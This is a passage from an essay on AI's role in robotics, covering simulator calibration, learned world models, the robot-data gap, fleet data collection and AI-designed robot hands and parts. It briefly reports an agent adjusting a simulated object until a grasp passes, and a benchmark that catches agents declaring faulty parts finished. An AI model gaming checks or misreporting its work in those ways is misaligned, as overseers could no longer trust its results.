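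Agents can also recreate real scenes in simulation. According to Huxiu, the researcher Lingxiao Guo gave Astra camera footage and movement data from a real robot, and Astra calibrated the cameras, rebuilt the scene and set its physical parameters in MuJoCo, a widely used simulator. In *Agentic RSR* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 reconstructed all 18 workspaces it attempted, in 2.2 rounds on average. However, the test of success was visual, and the average depth error was about 8 cm. Much of this error may be in the background, but an 8 cm error in the position of a cup would make the gripper miss it.

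Looking right is also not enough. No photograph would have told Hickok how heavy the bin was. To calibrate a simulator, an engineer or agent records a real movement and adjusts the unknown quantities θ until the simulated movement matches it:

minimise Σ (real position − simulated position given θ)²

with the sum taken over the recorded instants. For instance, a cup that leaves the gripper at 0.5 metres per second and slides 4 cm has μ = v²/2gd, or about 0.32. The cup's mass cancels out of that formula, so the slide tells the agent nothing about mass, and the robot has to lift the cup to find out. A more intelligent agent could choose more informative movements, but it would still need a robot to make them. There are also errors that no choice of θ can fix, as *TDC* (2026) points out, because the simulator's model of contact is itself too simple.

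Calibrating a simulated scene to reproduce a successful real grasp might also let bad grasps succeed in it. In *Agentic Real2Sim* (2026), for example, one agent shifts an object slightly until the simulated grasp succeeds, as the real one did.

*SimEX* (Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that rough simulators can reduce the number of physical trials needed. The system gives a coding agent, here Claude Fable 5.1, a picture of the workspace and a description of the objects.

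1. The agent builds an approximate simulation.
2. It invents tasks for itself, finds out where its code fails and improves a general toolbox of functions for seeing and moving.
3. The real robot makes one attempt at the actual task.
4. The agent replays the same program in simulation and, if the result differs in a way that matters, changes the simulator until the two agree.
5. It writes several possible repairs, tries them in the corrected simulator and picks one for the next real attempt.

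After five real attempts per task, or about ten minutes of robot time, the researchers froze the toolbox and tested it. The robot succeeded in 26 of 30 trials at putting plates in a tote, folding a towel and scanning barcodes. A method that trained only in simulation succeeded in 2, and a version of ENPIRE limited to the same five attempts succeeded in 3, though ENPIRE was meant for long series of trials. Hu and colleagues' simulation of the towel was crude, so the agent evidently didn't need accurate physics to find useful methods.

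The system did need the physical attempts. In a larger experiment, where a second simulator stood in for the real world, the barcode programs almost always failed before the first correction. Success on the barcode tasks in that experiment rose from 67% to 82% when GPT-6 Astra replaced GPT-5.5. A better general-purpose model therefore achieved more with the same number of trials, as proponents of fast progress expect. On the real robot, a person still reset the scene after each attempt.

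Writing a simulator's physics code is harder for agents than using an existing simulator. *WorldSolver* (2026) tested agents on programming solvers, the parts of a simulator that compute how things move. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.7% and Claude Opus 5 scored 46.7%, though both models are older than Astra. Some of the other agents often failed to produce a program that ran.

### Learned world models

A world model is a neural network that takes current camera images and a series of robot commands and predicts the video that would follow. The policy receives the predicted images and issues more commands, and this repeats until a person or another AI model judges whether the task succeeded. Because the network learns from video, researchers don't have to write the physics by hand or specify properties such as the stiffness of a shirt.

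Google DeepMind adapted its video generator Veo 2 in this way. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) compared the model's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials. The model ranked eight versions of a policy accurately, though it predicted lower success rates than the robots achieved. It also revealed unsafe behavior that would be risky to look for on real robots. One simulated robot, told to close a laptop, did so while a pair of scissors was lying on it, and the real robot then did the same with props. The episodes lasted only eight seconds, and people had to score the videos. The model also had trouble simulating contact with small objects, and in one video a new object appeared beside the gripper.

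Other world models overestimate how well policies perform. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that policies did better inside two such models than on a real robot. A likely reason is that the training videos mostly show robots succeeding. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered successful movements to make them fail, for instance by opening the gripper too early, and executed them to confirm that they did. In one set of simulated tasks, a world model further trained on the standard data still predicted success for 80% of the failures. When the model was trained on altered movements and their outcomes, the figure averaged 38%. In tests on a real arm, it fell from 90% to 33%.

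The fix was only partial. In the main simulated comparison, the share of successful movements that the model wrongly predicted would fail rose from 31% to 38%, and on one set of longer tasks it still barely distinguished success from failure. Collecting training data for the real arm also required making the robot fail on purpose.

### Whether better AI would make simulators sufficient

Proponents can point out that all these methods are improving at once. Agents already reconstruct scenes, correct them using a few trials and improve with each new general-purpose model. Walking robots succeeded even though their simulators had imperfect physics, so simulators may only have to be accurate enough for policies to handle the remaining errors. Even Inference Magazine agrees that automated researchers could help to design better simulated environments.

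Sceptics reply that someone still has to check whether the simulator is accurate. In SoTA Letters, Selvaraj and Kuosmanen accept that simulation and world models could speed up data collection, but say that developers still have to validate every iteration on hardware. The standard procedure that Aljalbout and colleagues recommend ends with a real-world test, after which engineers adjust the simulator and retrain. Two of ENPIRE's agents showed why this test is needed when they solved a task in simulation but failed it on the robot.

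Very capable AI could make this problem worse because it would try more policies. Suppose an automated researcher tests 1,000 policies that would each succeed half the time in reality, and the simulator's errors vary from policy to policy with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The top scorer will appear to succeed about 82% of the time, purely because the simulator overestimates it the most. With ten policies, the overestimate would be only about 15 points. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) similarly warns that world models may misjudge a policy that reaches unfamiliar situations or exploits a flaw in the model. Testing the few top scorers on a real robot would expose the mistake with far fewer physical trials than testing all 1,000.

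Durability is the sceptics' best example. Inference Magazine doubts that a simulation could show how a new touch-sensing material would stand up to a month of intense use. A common rule for wear, Archard's law, is

volume worn away = k × load × sliding distance / hardness

A simulator can supply the load and the sliding distance, but the wear coefficient k varies by orders of magnitude with the materials and lubrication, and engineers measure it by rubbing samples together. They could measure a familiar pair of materials once and reuse the result in every later design. A new material would need new measurements, and the rule doesn't cover cracks, fatigue or a connector that works loose.

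A good test of the proponents' view would be to have an agent build a simulator of an unfamiliar workshop from pictures and product data, then predict the success rates of 20 policies on tasks with difficult contact before the physical trials. Another AI would have optimised some of those policies inside the same simulator. Measuring each real rate to within five percentage points takes about 400 trials, or 8,000 in all, which XDOF's six stations could run in 17 days. If the predictions were mostly right, developers could use physical trials only for spot checks.

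Repeating the SimEX experiment with each new generation of models, with zero, one or five real attempts allowed, would show whether more capable AI needs fewer real attempts. In a durability test, the agent would have to predict when a new fingertip will wear out, and a robot would then use the fingertip for a month. Confirming the prediction would still take that month, but if it was correct, engineers could rely more on the simulator for the next fingertip made of the same material.

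## Collecting robot data in the real world

Correcting a simulator requires real trials, and training a policy by imitation requires recordings of someone doing the task. Language models learn by predicting the next word, so they could be trained on the large amount of text people had already put online for other reasons. A robot policy needs the camera images at each instant paired with the command sent to the motors, and until recently hardly anyone had a reason to store such pairs.

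Thousands of industrial robots work around the clock, but their owners save little of the data, as Ken Goldberg of UC Berkeley notes in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025). Most of that data would show the same weld or paint stroke over and over. Recordings are also specific to a robot's body, so commands for an arm with a gripper must be converted before a humanoid with five-fingered hands can use them.

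### The 100,000-year gap

Goldberg's editorial is best known for its estimate of how far robot data lags behind text:

1. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images that companies use to train a large vision-language model.
2. The largest set of teleoperated robot recordings that anyone had reported by August 2025 ran to about one year.
3. Collecting it took a little less than a year. At that rate, a robot dataset as large as a language model's is 100,000 years away.

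Goldberg takes the first number from a post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence and doesn't show how it was calculated, but the calculation is easy to reconstruct for text. Someone who read 250 words a minute, day and night, would read 131 million words a year. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which would take that reader 86,000 years.

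The third step is the weakest because it holds the rate of collection constant. By November 2025, the robot-learning company Generalist was collecting more than 10,000 hours a week, according to its post *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*. That is 59 years of recordings per year, which would cut the wait to 1,700 years. If the rate also doubled every year, the wait would be under 11 years. Even a collector who started at Goldberg's rate of one year of recordings per year would need only 17 years if that rate doubled annually.

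Generalist's hours don't meet Goldberg's definition, though, because he counts only video combined with robot motor commands, and Generalist's data comes mostly from people wearing recording devices. Teleoperated data has grown more slowly. Nvidia trained GR00T 2 on about 23,500 hours of it, or 2.7 years, according to *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026). Unless another company holds a larger set, the gap by Goldberg's definition was still about 37,000-fold in November 2026.

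An hour of reading is also an odd unit for measuring robot data. It contains about 15,000 words. An hour-long recording of a two-armed robot taking 50 commands a second, with 14 numbers in each, contains 2.5 million numbers, not counting images. Most of those numbers barely differ from the ones before, so a model doesn't learn 170 times as much from the recording as from the reading. Nobody knows how much text an hour of robot data is equivalent to.

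The calculation also leaves out what a robot can learn from the text and images themselves, although VLAs and GPT-6 Astra both draw on them. Models that use this approach are improving quickly. In Anthropic's tests on RoboDojo, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, against 27.6% for Fable 5.1, according to 易. Anthropic may have added robot data to the newer model, but it is very unlikely to have added 100,000 years of it.

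Goldberg agrees that data will eventually produce general-purpose robots and disputes only the timing. In *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026), he says the data shortage is mainly in manipulation and dexterity, where friction and touch matter. This narrower claim has held up better than the 100,000-year figure, since general-purpose models are also weakest at tasks that require precise contact.

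### Recording people, with and without a robot

Teleoperation produces the most directly usable recordings because they include the commands that moved the robot. They are also the most expensive. If an operator earns $5 an hour and a robot with $30,000 of parts lasts 6,000 hours, each hour of operation costs $10. If half of each shift is spent resetting the scene and making repairs, an hour of recordings costs $20. If work also takes seven times as long by teleoperation as it ordinarily does, recording what is normally an hour's work costs $140. Generalist also points out that teleoperated movements are less fluid.

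Hand-held grippers let people collect data without a robot. A person does the job with pincers shaped like a robot's gripper while cameras and position sensors record the gripper's path, which a robot arm can then follow using inverse kinematics. The person works at close to normal speed, and if half the shift is again lost, an hour of recordings would cost $10 plus the device. Generalist uses a wearable version it calls "data hands", which capture small movements as well as images, according to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*. At 40 hours each, 250 people could record 10,000 hours in a week.

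A robot may be unable to follow parts of a path recorded with a hand-held gripper, because a human arm can reach around obstacles that would stop a robot's elbow. Nvidia's GR00T 2 policy still assembled a toy truck with a YAM arm in 60% of attempts, even though its only demonstrations of that task came from such a gripper.

Video of people's bare hands is the cheapest source of data because workers can wear cameras while doing jobs they are already paid to do. In November 2026 Nvidia released 100,000 hours of such data from Human-1M, an internal collection of a million hours. The data pairs first-person video with head and hand tracking and written descriptions, according to *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O'Shei, 2026). The video doesn't record touch, a gap Brooks stressed, and O'Shei notes that it also lacks the forces at the joints and the limits of any particular robot's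 motors.

Before a robot can copy a hand, software has to translate the hand's pose. In EgoScale, an Nvidia project, each video frame yields the positions of 21 points on the hand. The software then converts them into the joint angles of a robot hand with 22 joints. A common way to do this is to find the angles q that

minimise Σ ‖pₖ(q) − xₖ‖²

where xₖ is the position of a point on the human hand and pₖ(q) is where the matching point on the robot hand would be. EgoScale's policies learned better from full joint angles than from the wrist or fingertips alone, according to *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026).

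Even a well-translated pose isn't a motor command. *HubEgo-100K* (2026), which describes another large video collection, lists three established ways to handle this problem. Developers can train a policy on human and robot data together, train it on human data and then on robot data, or use the video only to train the part of the network that interprets images.

Goldberg didn't expect anyone to recover precise 3D finger and object movements from ordinary video in the foreseeable future. Fifteen months later, Nvidia's free EgoHand model reconstructs a hand's 3D shape and pose from a single first-person camera. It learned partly from motion-capture recordings accurate to less than a millimetre, according to 智东西's *诺亦腾机器人高精度手部数据开放* (2026). The model's own error could be much larger. EgoHand also doesn't recover object movements or grip force, and much of YouTube's 35,000 years of video shows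 people from across the room. Goldberg's prediction looks too pessimistic for video recorded to capture hand movements, but still reasonable for other video.

Purpose-made video can be very varied, covering more places than a robot laboratory could easily visit. The start-up Human Archive says it collects more than 2,000 hours a week. Its *500hr-samples* dataset covers 5,562 people, for an average of about five minutes each, in places such as hotels, restaurants and factories.

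| Collection | Hours | Years |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T 2, hand-held grippers | 10,000 | 1.1 |
| GR00T 2, teleoperation | 23,500 | 2.7 |
| Generalist, November 2025 | 270,000 | 31 |
| GR00T 2, human video | 403,000 | 46 |
| Generalist, April 2026 | over 500,000 | over 57 |
| Nvidia's Human-1M, in full | 1,000,000 | 114 |
| Goldberg's target | 876,000,000 | 100,000 |

Generalist compared its 270,000 hours of data with the largest robot datasets, and said it had collected the data with both robots and recording devices. When it later announced GEN-1, Generalist said it had trained the base models of both GEN-0 and GEN-1 without any robot data. Nearly all the large numbers in the table are therefore for recordings of people.

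### Robots that record their own work

A robot that does paid work produces data at almost no extra cost. Goldberg's preferred solution is to use conventional engineering to make robots reliable enough to sell, then train better policies on the data they record. He gives Waymo's robot taxis and Ambi Robotics' package-sorting machines as examples. Over four years, Ambi's machines recorded 22 years of data while sorting more than 100 million packages. Goldberg co-founded Ambi, so he has a commercial interest in this approach.

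The Ambi numbers also show its main weakness, which is that all the data comes from one job. They work out at about 520 packages an hour, or one every seven seconds, for 22 years, and only the packages vary. Goldberg expects the data to help with related skills, as it did when Ambi moved from sorting packages to stacking them. Nobody knows how many such steps lie between stacking packages and loading a dishwasher.

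Robots can also collect data by practising. In 2016 Google had as many as 14 arms pick objects out of bins for two months and recorded about 800,000 grasps. In Google DeepMind's AutoRT project, described in 2024, a language model proposed tasks for as many as 20 office robots at a time, and the robots made 77,000 attempts over seven months. Both projects needed staff on hand. Agents that write their own reset programs and success checks, as in ENPIRE, have since removed much of the staff's work for tabletop tasks.

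Most of what a robot records while practising is mediocre, so a policy trained to imitate all of it would learn bad movements too. Physical Intelligence dealt with this in 2025 when it trained π*0.6 on demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and corrections by human operators. A second network estimates the chance of success at each moment. If the estimate falls from 70% to 50% when a robot shifts its grip on a cup, the training software labels the shift as worse than expected. The policy trains on both good and bad movements with their labels, and developers then instruct it to produce the good kind. Physical Intelligence reports that this more than doubled the work done per hour on some of its hardest tasks and roughly halved the failures.

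Data from deployed robots includes the mistakes that a particular policy makes on a particular robot, which no video of a skilled worker shows. But the supply depends on having robots in use, and customers won't pay for robots that fail too often.

### What more data buys

Generalist found that the benefit of more pretraining data follows a power law:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

D is the amount of pretraining data, and D_c and α are constants that Generalist fits to its measurements for each set of tasks. L is the prediction error after the model has also trained on the task. It measures how far the model's predicted movements are from a person's, on recordings that the developers held back from training.

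If α is 0.2, doubling the data reduces the error by 13%, and halving the error takes 32 times as much data. Starting from 270,000 hours, that would be 8.6 million hours, or 16 years of collection at 10,000 hours a week. The law makes progress predictable, but each further gain takes more hours than the last. The law also held only for large enough models. Generalist's one-billion-parameter models soon stopped improving, while those with six or seven billion continued to learn.

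Generalist also ran blind comparisons on real robots, because a lower prediction error doesn't automatically make a robot more successful. More pretraining raised success rates in these comparisons. The best results, up to 99%, came from models that were also trained on more than 550 hours of recordings of the task itself.

GEN-1, which Generalist announced in April 2026, needs about one hour of robot data per task. Generalist gives success rates for three tasks:

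| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service a robot vacuum cleaner | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Fold a box | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Pack a phone | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The gain from the first column to the second is good evidence that pretraining on recordings of people helps. The second gain is harder to interpret, but most of it probably came from better methods. The average failure rate fell from 36% to 1% while the data less than doubled, and Generalist had also changed its pretraining methods, added reinforcement learning and improved the software that runs the model. Better methods probably also explain most of the gain in speed. GEN-1 folds a box in 12 seconds, and Generalist partly credits recordings of people working at full speed, but GEN-0 learned from the same kind of recordings and took 34 seconds.

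The next model, GEN-1.5, can attempt a new task after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, with no further training, according to 极客公园's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*. After learning to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, it swept them in with a banana instead. Generalist likens the demonstration to a reminder of something the model can almost do already, which suggests that the model's ability still comes mostly from the hours of earlier data.

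Nvidia's results with human video are similar. In EgoScale, average task completion rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000, which Nvidia calls the first scaling law for robot dexterity. Extrapolating from those two points is unreliable. A straight line through them on a logarithmic scale would reach perfect completion at about 170,000 hours, but in GR00T 2, progress on a different set of 72 real-robot tasks rose from 50% to 70% as Nvidia scaled up the human video in a mix that eventually held 403,000 hours. EgoScale also depended on 50 hours of carefully matched human recordings and four hours of robot data to connect the video to the robot, whose hand was shaped much like a human one.

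GR00T 2 needs little data for each new task. Docca writes that it completed 40 of 50 tasks at least once without any demonstrations. The average success rate without demonstrations is a better guide to how useful it would be, and 易 reports that this was 40%. One demonstration per task raised the average to 71%, and five, which took under three minutes of robot time, raised it to 95%.

*GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) isolates the effect of human video more cleanly. It increased the video from zero to 7,831 hours in four steps and kept everything else the same, including the robot data, the number of training steps and the demonstrations of each task. Success on real robots rose with each increase in video. Each version had only 80 trials, so each success rate is uncertain by up to 11 percentage points either way, and the upward trend is more reliable than the size of any one gain.

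The kind of data a developer adds matters as much as the amount. Researchers at Tsinghua University collected more than 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and tested the resulting policies in over 15,000 physical trials. Success in new environments with new objects rose roughly as a power law in the number of environments and objects in the training data. Once the researchers had a moderate number of demonstrations for each environment or object, more demonstrations added almost nothing. Four people could collect enough varied data in an afternoon for a policy to succeed about 90% of the time at either of two simple tasks. Generalist likewise reports that data quality and diversity matter more than volume.

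Except for the Tsinghua work, these results come from the models' developers, who also chose the tasks. Outside tests are rarer and less favorable. Nvidia included EgoScale's human video in GR00T N1.7, the predecessor of GR00T 2, but on Hickok's cheap robot arm, that model succeeded less than half as often as Galaxea 0.5. The comparison is harsh because the arm had a simple gripper and all the task training was simulated, but it is relevant to buyers with similar hardware.

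### How long a fleet would take

If N robots each record h useful hours a day, they need

H / (N × h) days

to collect H hours. Suppose each robot runs for 20 hours a day and loses half of them to resets, charging and repairs, so that h is 10.

| Robots | 1 million hours | 876 million hours (Goldberg's target) | 87.6 million hours (ten times less) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 years | 2,400 years | 240 years |
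| 10,000 | 10 days | 24 years | 2.4 years |
| 1,000,000 | 2.4 hours | 88 days | 9 days |

At 10 hours of teleoperation a day, one robot would need 27 years to match Nvidia's 100,000 hours of open data, which fits O'Shei's claim that it would take decades, but a hundred robots would need only 100 days.

In this formula, an algorithm that needs a tenth of the data has the same effect as a fleet ten times larger. The algorithm would be far quicker to deploy, because nobody has to build it in a factory. It saves proportionally less time if the fleet is already growing. A company that starts with 10,000 robots and doubles its fleet at the end of each year would reach Goldberg's target in about four and a half years. The more efficient algorithm would cut that to 1.7 years, a reduction by a factor of less than three.

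A tenfold improvement in data efficiency is plausible. GEN-1, released only five months after GEN-0, matched it in some of Generalist's tests with a tenth of the task-specific data. Human learning is a more distant benchmark. A 20-year-old can load a dishwasher after about 117,000 waking hours, roughly 1/7,500 of Goldberg's target. Evolution gave that person a head start, but a robot also gets one from its earlier training.

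Fleets of this size are now realistic. Chinese factories built more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, and ifeng cites an official forecast of over 100,000 for the year. If all 100,000 recorded ten useful hours a day, they would reach the target in 2.4 years, but few of them yet have that much useful work to do.

Each hour of robot operation also yields more useful data when a large fleet is spread across many places. A million robots in a million homes would record more variety in one morning than a hundred laboratory robots could in years, and the Tsinghua experiments found variety most valuable.

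People with cameras could do the same without waiting for the robots. A million people recording 40 hours a week would reach 876 million hours in 22 weeks. At $5 an hour, their wages would total $4.4 billion, less than half of OpenAI's reported operating loss for its latest quarter. A lack of money or factories therefore doesn't explain why nobody has closed the gap with human video. Companies may doubt that the last 800 million hours would be worth paying for, given how much such recordings leave out.

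### Where AI saves time

Most of the desk work in data collection can now be automated. *Build Training-Ready Physical AI Datasets with Two Prompts in NVIDIA Cosmos* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes coding agents that select, vary, generate and label training data. EgoHand does labelling that once required motion-capture equipment. Docca describes another NVIDIA tool that converts human video into simulated robot demonstrations.

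Choosing what to record may be worth more. Generalist already compares data from different suppliers to see which improves its models most, and an automated researcher could do this continuously. It might notice that a policy fails with glass lids, find that the dataset contains almost none, and ask a hundred people to record themselves cooking with one. If repeated demonstrations add as little as the Tsinghua researchers found, choosing well could remove the need for a large share of the recording hours.

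Even with advanced AI, each remaining hour of data would take an hour to record. Generalist's computers process 6.85 years of recordings per day of training, so they could go through all 270,000 hours in four and a half days. Collecting those hours at 10,000 a week would take 27 weeks. Faster training could save at most four and a half days, whereas a method that learned as much from a tenth of the recordings would save 24 weeks.

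## AI design of robot bodies and parts

A robot hand's motors limit how hard it can grip, and more recordings or better policies can't change that. Premise 2 therefore has to hold for bodies as well as policies. If designing a robot is a research problem, automated research should produce better hands, arms and legs.

### A search inside a search

Engineers usually design a robot's body first and look for a policy afterwards. Co-design optimises the two together. If m is a body, p is a policy and R(m, p) is the total reward the policy earns with that body, the goal is to find

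max over m of [ max over p of R(m, p) ]

The inner search finds the best policy for one body. The outer search compares bodies, each with its own best policy.

Comparing robot bodies without the inner search can favour the wrong one. Suppose a robot dog crosses 10 metres of rubble with a policy trained for its legs. With longer legs and the same policy, it crosses only 3 metres because every step lands in the wrong place, but after retraining it crosses 14. A designer who compared 10 with 3 would discard the better body. The survey *Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that a minor change to a body can make its old policy useless, so researchers typically retrain from scratch for every candidate.

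Evolution was an early way to reduce that computation. In 1994 Karl Sims bred virtual creatures made of blocks. His program kept the ones that swam or walked best and copied them with random changes to both the body and the network controlling it. *LACE-CRAFT* (2026) describes some later methods that start each new body with its parent's trained policy, and others that protect an unusual body from competition until its policy has adapted. In 2021 Agrim Gupta and colleagues combined evolution with learning during each simulated creature's lifetime. Bodies that evolved on harder terrain learned new tasks faster, so a good body can make the search for a policy easier.

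RoboGrammar (2020) reduced the number of bodies to consider by using a graph grammar, a set of rules for connecting parts, such as which pieces can attach to a body segment and where a leg can end. The search skips bodies whose parts don't join up, but it also can't find any body the rules don't describe.

Differentiable simulation makes each step of the search better informed. An ordinary simulator reports how far a robot walked. A differentiable one also computes how that distance would change if each leg were slightly longer or thicker. If the simulator updates the robot's state by s(t+1) = F(s(t), a(t), m), where a(t) is the command at time t, the effect of the body on the final result L is

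dL/dm = Σ over t of [ ∂L/∂s(t+1) × ∂F/∂m ]

With this information, a program can improve hundreds of features of a body at once instead of changing them at random. In 2023, David Matthews and colleagues used this approach to design a soft walking robot within seconds on a consumer-grade computer. They cast it in silicone, and it walked when they pumped air in and out.

The most useful shortcut for comparing robot hand designs is to share one control policy across them. In *House of Dextra*, Fay, Djapri and colleagues (2025) trained one policy on thousands of simulated hands, giving it a description of each hand as an input. They then used it to compare how well 2,000 designs rotated objects, which took 5.2 hours. Training a policy for one standard research hand took them two hours, so training 2,000 separate policies would have taken about 4,000 hours, or five and a half months, on the same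 computer.

A shared policy gives only a lower bound on what a body can do. The best hand turned objects at 1.85 radians per second with the shared policy and 3.3 after further training specific to that hand. The search may have rejected another hand that would have improved even more with such training.

Fay and colleagues built four of the hands from 3D-printed parts and standard motors, without cameras or touch sensors. The best, which had three fingers, rotated 15 of 17 unfamiliar objects, while a human-like hand rotated three. The simulator had also ranked the three-fingered hand first, but it overestimated the hand's speed. The simulated speed was 1.85 radians per second, or 3.4 seconds per full turn, while the real hand took between 5 and 15 seconds on the objects with published times. People designed the modular parts, assembled the hands and tuned the motor controllers.

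*Generating Robot Hands from Human Demonstrations* (2026) removes policy training from the search. The hands copy a person's fingertip positions through inverse kinematics, so the search looks for the linkage that does this most accurately over four million frames of human movement. For hands with coupled joints, a network that proposes promising starting designs reduced the search from about five hours to 30 minutes. A 3D printer made each hand in one piece, with working joints, and people removed the supports and fitted the motors. Under teleoperation, a two-fingered hand with six motors picked up a napkin, and hands with three motors twisted off a lid and inserted a key.

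### Language models as designers

A language model can shorten the outer search for a body because it starts with some prior knowledge of what works. In Fang, Ma and Sun's *RoboMoRe* (2025), the model proposes each body together with a reward function suited to it, since a reward written for running may penalise a body that is better at jumping. The resulting designs beat human-engineered ones on eight simulated tasks.

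Current general-purpose models can design a whole robot from a written brief. *ArtifactArena* (Tiwary, Mayo and colleagues, 2026) had 21 models design robots that try to push each other off a platform in simulation. The models chose the shapes, materials and motors and wrote the controllers. GPT-6 Astra's best robot came first with a rating of 1539, against 1310 for Claude Fable 5.1's, which implies it would win about 79% of their matches. Most models did best when the organisers' software returned detailed results from each match. They often did worse when they could run their own design laboratory, partly because they invented tests that didn't predict tournament results.

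In *Task2Hand*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) applied a coding agent to a harder problem, designing a hand that can turn an object in either direction without dropping it. The agent wrote the hand's geometry, checked it for collisions, tested its grip and trained a policy. It ran the tests that took little compute first, so it spent no training time on hands whose fingers overlapped. After 74 versions, the simulated hand succeeded in 45.6% of attempts with a hexagonal prism, compared with 37.3% for LEAP, an open-source research hand. With a cylinder, the success rates were 70.8% for the agent's hand and 51.6% for LEAP.

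A person set the direction between rounds, for example by pointing out that the object kept drifting outwards. When the agent worked alone from the original brief, none of its hands could turn an object both ways. The comparison with LEAP also favours the new hand, because nobody had adapted LEAP to this task. Wang, Gao and colleagues show a physical prototype, but all their scores come from simulation.

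### 135 robots built by hand

The best test of AI-designed bodies is *RoboBuilder* (2026), in which Nehme, Nam and colleagues at MIT had four AI agents design small robots to cross obstacles such as a wall, a gap and a rope. The agents chose from 132 types of parts compatible with toy bricks and could add a 3D-printed part of their own. They also wrote a timed sequence of motor commands for the robots, which had no sensors and no policy in the usual sense. People built 135 robots, and the assembly, repairs and testing took about 240 hours.

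In the first attempt, fifteen designs crossed their obstacles in a simulator based on published data about the parts, but none did so on the real course. Claude Opus 5.5 then requested bench tests, such as hanging bricks from a joint until it gave way. The friction pins resisted only 4.5 newton-millimetres of torque, less than a fifth of the 24.5 used in the simulator. The agent used these measurements and videos of real runs to rebuild the simulator before the main experiment.

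| Difficulty | Tasks solved in simulation | Solved designs that crossed for real | Tasks that yielded a working robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 98% | 77% | about 75% |
| Level 2 | 70% | 68% | about 48% |
| Level 3 | 48% | 42% | about 20% |

Each robot had up to three tries and needed only one success. Between tries, builders repaired broken parts but kept to the agent's design. At the first two levels, agents watched videos of their failures and redesigned the robots once, which raised the share of working designs from 73% to 93%. Nehme and colleagues tested the redesigns on the same obstacle, so the gain doesn't show that the agents would do better on a new one.

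Random search and an evolutionary algorithm with the same simulation budget solved no tasks, because they kept producing wheeled and tracked vehicles for obstacles that required legs, booms or cord grippers. Opus 5.5 solved the task with its first basic idea in 57% of its runs. These models evidently know a good deal of practical mechanics, which supports premise 2. But they still needed to test their designs, since a single answer from the best model, with no simulator, solved only 20% of the easiest tasks and none of the others.

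Combining functions in one robot was much harder. Every agent could cross at least nine of the ten easiest obstacles with separate robots, but when each agent designed a single robot for all ten, none of those robots crossed more than six on the real courses. For instance, the rope calls for a light robot that hangs, and the wall calls for one that can reach. A general-purpose robot has many more conflicting requirements like these.

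### Parts written as code

Real robots need parts that are more precise than toy bricks. Language models can write such parts as programs in a CAD (computer-aided design) language. A few lines might define a bracket by drawing a 40 by 20 mm rectangle, making it 5 mm thick and cutting two 3.2 mm holes. An agent can change one number and regenerate the part. In SoTA Letters, Selvaraj and Kuosmanen say this is starting to move hardware design into the computer.

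Models now generate the shapes of parts very well. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 95.9% on *BenchCAD* (2026), which covers 106 families of industrial parts, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (2026) argues that such benchmarks reward resemblance, whereas an engineer needs a part that can carry its load. Its agents receive a stress calculation for each design. It also found in May that language models couldn't produce drawings with engineering-grade tolerances, the limits on how far a dimension may be off.

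Newer tests cover more of this, but each has gaps. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) checks tolerances and looks for silent failures, in which an agent declares a faulty part finished, but it includes no multi-part assemblies. *CADEngBench* (2026) includes stress analysis of single parts but not heat, buckling or contact between parts. *Can It Actually Work?* (2026) has agents design complete moving mechanisms, but so far only as CAD models.

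Agents can also operate ordinary design software through its graphical interface. *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents* describes this approach as too slow and error-prone for rapid redesign. GPT-6 Astra still takes about 40 minutes on a typical task in a general test of computer use, down from 75 for its predecessor, so writing code will probably remain the faster way to design parts.

### Why so many results are walkers or soft robots

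Most co-design research focuses on locomotion, and *Co-design is powerful and not free* (2025) describes systematic co-design for manipulation as still in its infancy. Walking is easy to score by distance, and simulators model it fairly well. A soft robot cast in one piece has no bearings, screws or internal wiring, so a simulation that omits them loses little accuracy.

A motorised hand's cables have to bend with the joints, its motors heat up, and someone has to be able to reach its screws. A design loses no reward for failing to meet a requirement that the reward function, R, leaves out. No RoboBuilder task rewarded easy assembly, and the typical successful robot had 114 pieces, 2.6 times as many as the leanest design for the same task. It would take about 80 minutes to assemble, and pieces already in place would block 20 others from being inserted.

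Researchers can add missing design goals. When Nehme and colleagues asked for lighter robots, the agents typically cut the weight by 30 to 48%. *Large Language Models for Model-Based Robot Design* (2026) has a language model write an engineering model of the whole problem, then chooses components from catalogues. But each new goal needs its own model and data. Fay and colleagues' search leaves out flexibility, materials and alternative types of actuator. Task2Hand's simulation omits manufacturing tolerances, slack in the joints, stretch in the cables and motor heat.

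### The trade-offs in one finger

A robot finger 80 mm long that presses with 10 newtons at its tip, enough to support a kilogram, needs a torque of 0.08 × 10 = 0.8 newton-metres at the knuckle. A motor small enough to fit inside the finger might sustain 0.001 newton-metres, so it needs an 800 to 1 gearbox. If the motor spins at 10,000 turns a minute, the knuckle takes 1.2 seconds to bend 90 degrees. With such high gearing, the finger also barely yields when it hits something.

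A motor fifty times as strong would need only 16 to 1 gearing, but it would have to be in the forearm and pull the finger by a tendon. If the tendon acts 8 mm from the knuckle's axis, a torque of 0.8 newton-metres puts 0.8 / 0.008 = 100 newtons of tension on it. The tendon will stretch, rub against its guides and eventually fray, and bending the wrist will change its tension.

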